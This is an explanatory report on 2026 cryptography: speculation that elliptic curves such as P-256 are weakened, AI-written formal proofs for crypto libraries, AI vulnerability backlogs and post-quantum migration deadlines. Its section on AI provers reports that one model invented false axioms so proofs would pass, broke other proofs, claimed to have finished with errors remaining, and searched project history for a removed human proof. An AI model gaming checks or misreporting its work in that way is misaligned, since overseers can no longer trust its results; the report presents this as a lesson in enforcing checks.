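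The NSA also accepted hybrids of old and new key exchanges, which it had previously advised against. Valsorda reads this as a sign of haste, since the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid. The change does not help identify the weak algorithm, because that hybrid combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM and remains secure even if the curve is weak, as long as ML-KEM is secure.

Valsorda's argument against the new threat being a quantum attack is plausible but not conclusive. Earlier in 2026, a new Google estimate of the resources needed to solve discrete logarithms led to tighter migration deadlines, according to the security company Keyfactor. Officials may therefore treat a quantum attack that needs fewer resources as urgent before anyone has built a machine that can run it. However, the NSA described the new threat as existing "alongside" its concerns about quantum computing, which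 better fits an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

Bruce Schneier was surprised at first that the NSA wanted people to move to newer, less studied algorithms, which he would have expected to be more vulnerable to AI. He then inferred from the NSA's examples that someone had found a weakness in elliptic curves. Schneier (2026) later added in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that he had "just heard from a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He did not know the details, and his source considered other algorithms safe for now.

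| Person | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filippo Valsorda | 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected | Inference from the NSA's advisory |
| Ryan Hurst | The public wording cannot show whether Valsorda is right | Inference from older NSA guidance |
| Nadim Kobeissi | The omission of P-256 is weak evidence of a break | Inference from older NSA guidance |
| Bruce Schneier | P-256 is broken in the cryptographers' sense | Secondhand report from an unnamed source |
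| Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | People should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected | Advice from someone who was briefed |

Prince is the only person in the table who has publicly confirmed being briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his post, in which he calls the matter "a big deal" and says Cloudflare cannot yet give all the details. His advice covers nearly all the public-key cryptography in use before the post-quantum standards. That would be sensible for someone who wants everybody to upgrade, whether the weakness is in RSA, elliptic curves or both.

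P-256 is the most likely candidate, more because of Schneier's report than the NSA's list. Google's Chrome team has also announced that Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys, a much bigger commitment than a blog post. But these signs may not be independent. Schneier's source could have seen the research, or could have been repeating a conclusion that many cryptographers had reached from Valsorda's analysis. Curve25519 is a weaker guess. It has the same length as P-256 but a different structure, and int08h found only one report naming it, from an anonymous source.

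### What "broken" means

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. On the same day, Schneier relayed the report that P-256 was broken. Both claims can be true, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack takes less work than it should, even if nobody could ever finish the attack.

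In that sense, AES-128 has been broken since 2011, when an attack reduced the work of finding a key by two bits, and people rightly kept using it. SIKE was broken in the everyday sense as well. Keyfactor distinguishes between an attack that removes much of a scheme's security, like the one on HAWK; a total break, like SIKE's; and the failure of a hardness assumption that many schemes share, which Shor's algorithm threatens to cause for factoring and discrete logarithms.

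A report that P-256 is broken could therefore describe very different situations. The table subtracts hypothetical losses from P-256's 128-bit security level and again assumes a generous 10^18 steps a second.

| Bits lost (invented) | Steps the attack takes | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^126 | 2.7 trillion years |
| 20 | 2^108 | 10 million years |
| 40 | 2^88 | 10 years |
| 48 | 2^80 | 14 days |
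| 64 | 2^64 | 18 seconds |

A cryptographer could use the word "broken" for every row. The official assurances are hard to reconcile with the last row, but they do not distinguish among the others.

This is why the missing cost figure matters more than the missing name. If the companies named P-256 but gave no cost, its users would know what to replace but not how soon. They could not estimate when an attack would work, so they could not tell whether messages they had already sent were at risk. With a cost figure, they could decide whether to replace the algorithm over several years or shut some systems down until they had replaced it.

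A useful figure would specify the number of steps, how much memory the attack needs, what the attacker must have besides the public key, and whether the attacker has to repeat the work for every key. An attack that cost $10 million per key might be worth using against a foreign ministry but not against a shopper. If the attacker could pay $10 million once and then read everyone's messages cheaply, the shopper would be in danger too.

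Whitehouse has come closest to saying what an attack would cost. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he said that people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. This suggests that the attack is too expensive for criminal groups or that nobody can carry it out yet. Either could change, as the falling cost of breaking DES showed.

### If the weakness is small, and if it is practical

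Suppose the weakness is in P-256 and the attack saves 20 bits of work. The curve would still have 108 bits of security, out of reach of any computer. If P-384 lost the same proportion, it would fall from 192 bits to 162. Moving from P-256 to P-384 would then multiply the attacker's work by 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion, while the defender would do about 3.4 times as much arithmetic by schoolbook methods. Elliptic-curve cryptography would still be defense-dominant by a wide margin, provided the work needed for the attack kept climbing steeply with key length.

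Even a small weakness would undermine the evidence for the 128-bit rating. Shoup's proof supports the rating only in part, and the rest of the evidence was that mathematicians had not found a faster method since researchers proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. If AI companies found one within months of looking, four decades without a published attack is weaker evidence than people thought, both for this problem and for other hard problems.

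If a government can carry out the attack in practice, Buterin's version of the claim is false. Whitehouse said the threat would remain the domain of national security, but that would still leave ordinary people's elliptic-curve keys exposed to states, attackers Buterin thought they could resist.

Old messages would then be the hardest to protect, because forward secrecy does not help once someone can solve the underlying mathematical problem. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The other 30 percent would be exposed, along with anything an eavesdropper recorded before the switch to post-quantum encryption.

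Replacing signature schemes would become urgent too. Many organizations planned to do this after replacing key exchange, because a forger would have needed a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Hurst points out that a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers would let someone impersonate a server or sign a malicious software update without waiting for a quantum computer.

Hybrids of Curve25519 and ML-KEM should keep connections secret in either case, but if Curve25519 turned out to be weak, the hybrids would rely on ML-KEM alone. That would be unfortunate so soon after Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in ML-KEM.

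Organisations that know more than the public have responded with different urgency. The NCSC has not changed its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, and for most users it still recommends what its chief executive, Richard Horne, called a measured approach. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is too fast for a loss of two bits, but it would make sense if they expected the attack to improve, however much computation it takes today.

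A practical attack on elliptic curves would not give attackers the advantage in all of cryptography. Longer keys would still protect AES, and nobody has reported a practical attack on ML-KEM. But people who relied on the curves could no longer protect themselves by using slightly longer keys. They would have to replace the algorithm in every affected device, and that work would be part of the effort of defending.

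## Whether formal verification can keep pace

Replacing an algorithm means writing new code, which usually contains bugs. wolfSSL's ML-KEM code had a serious one, as did libgcrypt's newly added ML-DSA code. Formal verification is the most thorough way to prevent such bugs. It produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification for every input, so an attacker's AI cannot find an input that makes a correctly verified function give a wrong answer. Experts used to need months or years to write these proofs. AI systems can now write some of them in hours, but people still have to decide what to prove.

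### How a proof covers every input

Elliptic-curve programs constantly add numbers modulo a large prime p, which for Curve25519 is 2^255 − 19. The textbook answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Division is slow and can leak secrets through its timing, so programmers use a shortcut. Both a and b are smaller than p, so their sum s is smaller than 2p, and one subtraction is enough:

result = s − p if s ≥ p, and s otherwise.

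Suppose a programmer types > instead of ≥ in a function that adds a and b modulo p. The function then fails only when a + b equals p, returning p instead of 0. For Curve25519, a random test would hit that case about once in 2^255 attempts. A tester could try all 11 million pairs of inputs for ML-KEM, which uses the prime 3,329, but Curve25519 has about 2^510 pairs.

To verify the function, someone first writes the specification that, for all a and b from 0 to p − 1, the result equals (a + b) mod p. A programmer writes the code, and then a person or a machine proves that it meets the specification. If the sum s = a + b is less than p, the code returns s, which is its own remainder. If s is at least p, the code returns s − p. Subtracting p doesn't change the remainder, and because s is less than 2p, the result is between 0 and p − 1, the range of possible remainders. With the programmer's typing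 mistake, the proof fails at s = p, where the code returns a number too large to be a remainder.

People make mistakes in proofs too, so a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Users then don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is important when a language model wrote it. Lean, a widely used checker, has a deliberately small core that users must trust. Slides by Lean (2026) list several independent versions of this core, which should give different results if one has a bug. Other tools, such as Verus for the Rust language, give each claim to a solver that searches for a proof automatically. This saves work, but the solver is a much larger program to trust, and a small edit to the code can make it fail on a claim it previously proved.

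Real code is more complicated than the example because a 255-bit number doesn't fit into one processor register. The Rust library curve25519-dalek, which the messaging service Signal uses, splits each number into pieces. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, give a typical claim that someone has to prove about it:

value(add(x, y)) = (value(x) + value(y)) mod p,

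where "value" converts the pieces back into an ordinary number. A whole library needs hundreds of such claims, and many of them depend on one another.

### Verified code in use

*Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hülsing and Oliveira, 2024) points out that "formally verified" has several meanings. Each of the libraries below has a different set of proofs.

| Library | What its developers have proved | Where the code runs |
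|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Memory safety and correct results for most modern algorithms | Firefox and Linux |
| Fiat-Crypto | Correct arithmetic for elliptic curves | BoringSSL, and through it Chrome and Android |
| AWS-LC | Correct results and constant-time behavior for much of its elliptic-curve machine code | Amazon's cloud services and many Rust programs |
| mlkem-native | Memory safety of the C code; correct results, memory safety and constant-time behavior of the assembly code | AWS-LC and libOQS, an open-source post-quantum library |
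| libcrux | Safety and correct results for many core parts of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Signal |
| SymCrypt | Correct results for ML-KEM and SHA-3 in Rust | Test versions of Windows |
| corecrypto | ML-KEM and ML-DSA match NIST's standards | Apple's devices |

HACL* is one of the oldest formally verified cryptographic libraries. It consists of 245,000 lines in the verification language F*, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly (Bhargavan, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, 2026). That is about 1.8 lines of F*, including both program and proof, for every line that runs. Earlier projects needed more. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), the proofs for the CompCert compiler took six person-years and are eight times as long as the compiler itself, and the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 22 person-years. seL4 has about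 10,000 lines of code. At seL4's rate, a library of half a million lines would take more than a thousand person-years.

Fiat-Crypto, developed at MIT, avoids some of this work. It takes a prime and generates fast code for arithmetic modulo that prime. The proof covers the generator, so a new curve needs hardly any new proof. Its developers generated code for 80 primes.

Amazon's engineers verify the machine code itself. For Curve25519, AWS (2024) states that running a particular sequence of bytes on an Arm or Intel-type processor gives the same result as the mathematical definition. This guarantee depends on Amazon's model of the processor, the specification and the proof checker all being correct, but not on a compiler. The engineers later verified an implementation of AES-XTS, a way of encrypting stored data. They had optimized the code so heavily that, according to AWS's *Formally verified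 AES-XTS*, manual review could not guarantee its correctness.

The proofs for mlkem-native vary more in what they cover. AWS (2026) counts 191 proofs for the library's C code, which cover memory and type safety, and 36 for its assembly code, which also cover correct results and constant-time behavior. Kostic (2026), in *Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, says only some of the C code is proven to compute correct results. So the parts covered can't have a memory-safety bug like Heartbleed, but some of the C functions could still compute the wrong answer.

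Microsoft's engineers verify the Rust code in SymCrypt as its programmers wrote it. They use a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean, where they prove that it matches a specification that follows NIST's text almost line by line. The specification is a program, so the engineers can run it on official test cases to catch copying errors. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* also describes a dashboard that shows programmers what each proof covers and what it assumes.

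SC Media's *Apple releases quantum-resistant code and verification tools* reports that verifying Apple's library, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, uncovered errors that conventional testing had missed. The proofs took over 50,000 steps, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*. Verification need not make code slower. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a verified ML-KEM program for Intel-type processors that is as fast as the best unverified one.

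### Proofs written by AI

Language models could already verify small programs in 2025. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites a benchmark from that year with more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Each language had its own set of tasks, so the rates don't show how much harder Lean is. They are also weak evidence of how models would perform on a production library, where one change can invalidate proofs in a dozen other files.

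*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies AI provers to cryptographic code that blockchain companies use. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved two claims that a function's result never exceeds certain limits. The provers were good at routine steps like these, but people still had to find the loop invariants (statements that remain true each time a loop repeats) and work out the harder algebra.

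Progress since then has been fast. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, did better than systems designed for writing proofs when it was given whole lemmas to prove. In August, Sun and colleagues reported that a system built around the same assistant had verified most of a production library.

People gave CryptoProver, an AI system, the code of the curve25519-dalek library, a specification for each public function and a set of trusted facts about arithmetic. It wrote the hundreds of intermediate claims and their proofs in 11.4 hours, for $467 in model fees. Three people had worked for five months on the library's existing proof. The AI's version had 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the existing one, and about half as many lines. Only 88 functions had the same name and file in both versions,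 which suggests that the model did not simply reproduce a proof it had seen in training.

| Project | What AI wrote | Time and model fees | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek, with Claude Fable 5 | Intermediate claims and all proofs | 11.4 hours, $467 | Public specifications, trusted facts, order of work |
| curve25519-dalek, with Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 62.3 hours, $857 | The same |
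| A ChaCha20 library, with Claude Opus 4.8 | All proofs | 15 minutes, $4.14 | The specification |
| A safety checker for the Move programming language | Routine cases and proof repairs | 27 working days, fees unknown | New proof strategies |

The last project is one of the few with an estimate of the human time saved, though it isn't cryptographic. According to Lean, the work would have taken five or six months without AI.

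Comparing five months with 11.4 hours exaggerates the speedup, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The human team's five months are calendar time, whereas the AI's 11.4 hours began only after people had written the specifications, broken up the work and chosen its order. Sun and colleagues had also tuned the system on this library. The ChaCha20 result covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. Even if the true speedup is a tenth of what the two figures suggest, it is very large.

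The first version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof, which the model had invented. Ten of the 11 axioms were false, including one stating that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere.

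The model's instructions had forbidden it to add axioms or break proofs elsewhere in the library, but no program enforced those two rules. An automatic check already enforced the rule against changing a specification, and the model never broke that rule. Sun and colleagues therefore added similar checks for the other two. They also started each task in a fresh session, after noticing that the model had invented its axioms late in long sessions. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45.

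Sun and colleagues also ran the model without their checks and tools. That run cost $1,117, more than twice as much as the run with them. The model stopped after 7.4 hours and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained. It had also searched the project's history 38 times, apparently for the human proof, which Sun and colleagues had removed. A proof checker catches invalid steps but not false assumptions, so anyone who accepts proofs from an AI has to control which assumptions it may use.

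### The dispute over libcrux

People make the same kinds of mistake. Cryspen, which Bhargavan co-founded, advertised its library libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". Signal, which has roughly 40 million daily users according to bshastry's *Roughly one in twelve*, uses libcrux for ML-KEM. On February 5, 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* challenged Cryspen's claim with a list of bugs. Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's company, sells audits of cryptographic software, so it had something to gain from finding bugs.

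Most of the bugs were in code around the verified parts. One, which someone else had reported in November 2025, made some processors compute different results from others and caused decryption failures in Signal. In hpke-rs, a related library, a message counter could wrap around to zero and reuse a value that must never repeat.

Bhargavan replied on February 12. He accepted responsibility for introducing the bug that gave different results on different processors. He explained that parts of libcrux remained unverified, that its documentation listed them, and that the company was making its descriptions more precise. But he wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) records that the maintainers published an advisory the same day and credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues they had fixed.

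Within hours, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three more mistakes, this time in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. (CE Labs is the spin-off that took over Cryspen's cryptographic engineering in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).) The simplest of the three concerns decompression, which turns a short d-bit number y back into a number modulo 3,329. NIST's formula multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division correctly, one adds half the divisor first:

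correct: (3,329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down
libcrux's specification: (3,329 × y + 1,664) / 2^d, rounded down.

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1 and y = 0, the right answer is 0, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software slightly overstated the error by saying that the formulas disagree on every input. That is true for every size ML-KEM uses except d = 11, where they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

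The program itself used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build system accepted the relevant part without checking its proof. It also skipped the proof of a lemma stating that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into a single bit, because it skipped slow proofs by default. The documentation nevertheless listed that file as fully verified.

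Bhargavan and Kobeissi were both partly right. None of these three mistakes made the running code wrong, so Bhargavan's sentence about the code was true in a narrow sense. But users could not rely on a proof that the system never checked, and Kobeissi was right that the developers had proved less than the documentation stated. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sided with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

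Symbolic Software later reported problems in libcrux's ML-DSA code in *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026). In April, it criticized hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for verification, in *The Verification Facade* (2026). Klaus and colleagues also used hax, but only on simple functions for which they considered its translation reliable. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) analyzes 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library but thought Amazon handled them better, by documenting the limits clearly and checking the proofs automatically. The mlkem-native project, for example, publishes a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs.

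HACL* has had similar problems over a longer period. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C that connects the library to different computers, which is only 1,800 lines compared with 135,000 lines of generated code. This is good evidence that the proofs work, but only for the code they cover.

### What a correct proof leaves out

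A specification can also be correct but too weak. Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a common compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The new version also passed zlib's tests, but the example shows why someone has to read the theorem as well as confirm that the checker accepted the proof. Matthew Green made the same point about machine-checked cryptanalysis on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, where he wrote that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how someone states the theorem, and that judging the statement often takes an expert.

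Another gap is the compiler, which HACL*, libcrux and Apple's corecrypto all rely on to translate verified code faithfully. A compiler can also undo constant-time code, and Bhargavan acknowledged that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled version of libcrux resists side channels. Amazon closes this gap by verifying machine code. Since late 2025, its proofs have also shown that secrets do not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use, and that no secret reaches an instruction whose timing may vary, such as division. These proofs would have ruled out KyberSlash but not GoFetch, because the GoFetch leak came from the processor rather than the program.

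Verifying an implementation also does not show that the mathematical problem behind it is hard to solve. Even if a SIKE implementation had been proved correct, Castryck and Decru's attack would still have recovered its keys in an hour. Likewise, the proofs of AWS-LC's P-256 code establish only that the code computes points on the curve correctly, so they remain valid whatever the AI companies found in 2026.

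Machine-checking a security proof can catch some errors in the argument, although the proof still assumes that the underlying problem is hard. A checker would probably have caught the faulty step in the proof of OCB2. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports that AI agents can do a substantial part of the work of producing machine-checked proofs. How well they split a large proof into manageable lemmas still depends heavily on the model's capability, and experts still write the specifications.

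### Proved code and code that needs proof

For the basic algorithms, verification is keeping up with new code. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, said in Lean's slides, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." At least five groups have verified all or part of an ML-KEM program, although NIST published the standard only in 2024. The main post-quantum algorithms have had verified versions almost from the start, whereas programmers spent decades repairing unverified code for DES, MD5 and RSA.

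The data for software as a whole are poor. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* reported in 2025 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. That figure is a share rather than a growth rate, and it is already old, but AI clearly makes it easier to write code that nobody has proved correct. Son Ho's remark applies to one carefully managed library, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the browsers and servers that use such libraries.

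A hypothetical example shows why the size and stability of code matter. Suppose a team with AI tools can prove 50,000 lines a year. It could finish a cryptographic core of 20,000 lines in about five months. If 1,000 of those lines changed each year, keeping the proofs up to date would take about a week a year. The same team could never finish verifying an application of two million lines if programmers rewrote 400,000 of them a year. Even a team ten times as fast would need 20 years.

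AI may soon make proofs so easy to produce that speed no longer limits formal verification, but the need for a precise specification still would. NIST spent years writing and reviewing one for ML-KEM, and published test cases with it. No comparable specification exists for a web browser, and developers change what it should do every few weeks. A core cryptographic algorithm is also easier to verify because it takes some numbers and returns others, while an application has to handle networks, users, files and other programs running at the same time. Thousands of applications can share one verified core, so they all benefit from the same proof.

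The weakness of this strategy is that most flaws are outside the core, as the count by Lazar and colleagues and the OpenSSL flaws of January 2026 showed. A proof against NIST's standard would have caught wolfSSL's incomplete comparison in ML-KEM, because the standard requires comparing the whole message. But a proof of AES-GCM would not have caught the one-byte tags, because wolfSSL accepted them in its code for a message format. A verified P-256 would not have helped Botan either, because Botan accepted forged certificates without checking a signature.

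The next step would be to verify certificate handling and complete protocols, which are larger than the algorithms but still have written standards. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers have begun Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Lean's developers had to redesign part of it for work on this scale because its proof tools slowed down disproportionately as programs got longer. Until such projects succeed, the code that reads certificates and messages will mostly lack proofs, and its maintainers will have to fix bugs after other people find them.

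## How fast flaws can be patched and algorithms replaced

Replacing a failed algorithm takes much more work than fixing a bug. Cryptographers have to agree on a substitute, programmers have to write it into every product, certification authorities have to issue new certificates, and some owners have to buy new hardware. AI put pressure on both processes in 2026. Bug fixes are delayed mostly because people have to read the reports, while the move to new algorithms is delayed by the number of organizations and devices that have to change, which is in the thousands.

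### The backlog of unfixed bugs

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its models so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of them.

| Findings as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
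| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a published fix | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. He started with the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger marked 217 (about 4 percent) as fixed, another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported 193, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's larger figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of what Anthropic reported.

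Neither percentage fairly measures how fast maintainers work, because many of the reports were new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger had only 2,736 entries on September 8, so well over half of the later total appeared in the following eight weeks. Some duplicates may also be bugs that someone else has already fixed.

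The change over those eight weeks is more worrying, because Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings while the number marked fixed grew by 15. The ledger probably omits some fixes, and many of the new findings are candidates that nobody has checked. But even if the true number of fixes was ten times higher, AI still found possible flaws about 80 times as fast as maintainers fixed them.

Most of the delay in patching comes from deciding whether a report matters. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, estimated that assessing a report takes hours to days, whereas fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe AI reports as easy to generate, hard to process and seldom accompanied by a fix.

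Anthropic sent curl 45 reports, of which curl had published 34 by early November. Stenberg had judged that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones, and he had not yet assessed the other nine. At half a working day each, all 45 would occupy one person for more than four weeks and might produce only a handful of minor security fixes. These results could be consistent with the outside firms' finding that 94.2 percent of the reports they reviewed were real, because a bug can be real without giving an attacker anything useful. Stenberg considers AI much better at finding bugs than at understanding their effect on security.

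Anthropic has the same shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on October 8 that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, so they get the findings sooner but do more of the checking. On October 26, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because handling so many reports privately had become too much work. Attackers can now read about those flaws before curl's developers fix them, which is a reasonable risk only if the severity ratings are right.

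AI can also draft the fixes. An OpenAI system produced working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each in a single run costing $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026). That is about $1,270 per flaw. A maintainer still has to confirm that each patch removes the flaw and doesn't break anything else, so AI shortens only the drafting, which was already quick.

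Checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them appears to help get them fixed. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, 80 percent of which reportedly now have fixes. Each report included evidence that a maintainer could reproduce. The project is much smaller than Anthropic's, and the figure is self-reported, but AISLE's work on OpenSSL supports the same conclusion. AISLE supplied several of the fixes itself, and OpenSSL repaired all twelve flaws in one release.

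The backlog has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring about the published flaws, but it is weak evidence about the thousands whose details are still secret.

### How quickly cryptographic libraries respond

There are no separate backlog figures for cryptographic libraries, and outsiders can't calculate them from the ledger because Anthropic hides each affected project's name until the deadline for a fix has passed.

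The cases with published dates suggest that the maintainers of these libraries respond quickly to serious reports. wolfSSL's developers recorded a fix for their critical certificate flaw within a day. OpenSSL took 30 days to publish a fix for the memory error that Google's system found in 2024, and about six weeks for the most serious of AISLE's twelve flaws. Maintainers deal with critical reports first, so these times are probably shorter than average.

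A fix protects only the people who install it. Browsers update themselves within days, but wolfSSL is used in cars and industrial equipment. Each manufacturer has to put the corrected library into its own firmware, test it and get it onto devices that may rarely connect to the internet. Until then, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison easier too.

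Fixing some bugs also requires replacing keys, which most of the sites affected by Heartbleed were slow to do. Replacing an algorithm means changing the keys of everyone who uses it.

### How far the post-quantum migration has come

Developing and standardizing substitutes, the slowest step in replacing today's public-key cryptography, is already complete. NIST asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016 and published the first resulting standards in 2024. If researchers had begun looking for substitutes only when AI companies reported weaknesses in 2026, users would probably have had no well-tested replacement until the 2030s.

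Key exchange has moved to post-quantum algorithms fastest. Cloudflare said in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic on its network, and Britain's NCSC put the share of British internet traffic at about 70 percent in December 2026. A few companies control most of the web's browsers and large servers, so they could make the change through ordinary updates without most users noticing. These figures don't cover private networks, factory equipment or stored files, where progress is harder to measure.

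Most of the remaining work now has a deadline.

| Deadline | Who it applies to | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Suppliers of American national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| March 15, 2027 | Certification authorities and websites | Chrome stops trusting authorities' P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both finish migrating their own systems |
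| 2029 | Google | Google finishes its own transition |
| 2030 | American federal agencies | Agencies complete the transition |

An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, Otto reported. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their critical systems first. They can move unusually fast because they are young and rent much of their computing from cloud providers. Hospitals and electricity companies have older equipment and fewer engineers, so the AI companies' schedule is a poor guide to how long most organizations will need.

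### Recorded messages and forged signatures

Encryption and signatures need different deadlines because an attacker can decrypt recorded messages years later, whereas a forged signature is usually useless once everyone stops accepting the algorithm.

Suppose a company needs ten years of secrecy (x), takes four years to migrate (y) and faces a working attack in six (z). By Mosca's inequality, some of its data will be exposed, because x + y is greater than z. Since the attack comes after the migration ends, the longest exposure is

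x + y − z = 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 years.

| When the company sends a message | Must stay secret until | Attack works from | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | Year 6 | 4 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Year 6 | 6 |
| Year 4, just before the migration ends | Year 14 | Year 6 | 8 |

Even if the company switched every system tonight, the messages it sent today would be exposed for four years, because a faster migration can't protect anything an eavesdropper has already recorded. If progress in AI brought the attack forward from year 6 to year 3, before the migration ended, the longest exposure would rise from eight years to the full ten, because an eavesdropper could read messages sent in year 4 immediately.

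For signatures, the company only needs to finish migrating before the attack arrives, so y must be smaller than z. A four-year migration finishes two years early if the attack comes in year 6. If the attack comes in year 3, attackers can forge signatures for a year before the migration is complete.

This makes replacing signature schemes less urgent, but the replacement is harder to complete. Two people who adopt a new key exchange protect their conversation at once, whatever everyone else does. A website that adopts a new signature scheme gains little while browsers still accept the old one, because a forger can present a certificate that uses the old scheme. The protection begins only when browsers reject the old scheme, which cuts off every site that still depends on it.

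### Chrome's deadline for P-256

In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 3, 2026), Google announced that it intends to have Chrome show a full-page warning, starting March 15, 2027, on any site whose certificate chain includes an authority's P-256 key. The site's own key can still use P-256 for now, although Google urges operators to replace it.

Certificate authorities' keys come first because an attacker could do more damage with them. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that someone who obtains a website's key can impersonate only that site, but someone who obtains an authority's key can sign a certificate for any site. So an attack too expensive to use against one website might be worthwhile against an authority.

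Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 affected authority certificates, belonging to eight of the 43 organizations in Chrome's program. About 23 percent of the web's unexpired certificates depend on them by his count, and about 25 percent by Chrome's. Google's certification authority accounts for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points. Hurst, who founded that authority, says it chose P-256 because the curve's shorter signatures made connections faster, and because a quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time anyway. He had doubted that the NSA's December notice pointed to 256-bit curves, but he thinks Chrome's rule supports that interpretation.

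A quarter of the web's certificates must be replaced within 102 days, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline anyway. Many certificates last 90 days, and servers renew them automatically. Certificate authorities therefore have the tightest schedule. Any 90-day certificate they issue after December 15 will still be valid on March 15, so they have less than two weeks to start issuing from keys that Chrome will accept.

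How hard it is for a certificate authority to replace P-256 depends on whether it has suitable keys ready. DigiCert already had 53 intermediate certificates on larger elliptic curves and 11 on P-256, while all nine of Google's elliptic-curve intermediates used P-256. Let's Encrypt, the web's largest certificate authority, uses P-384, so it has nothing to change.

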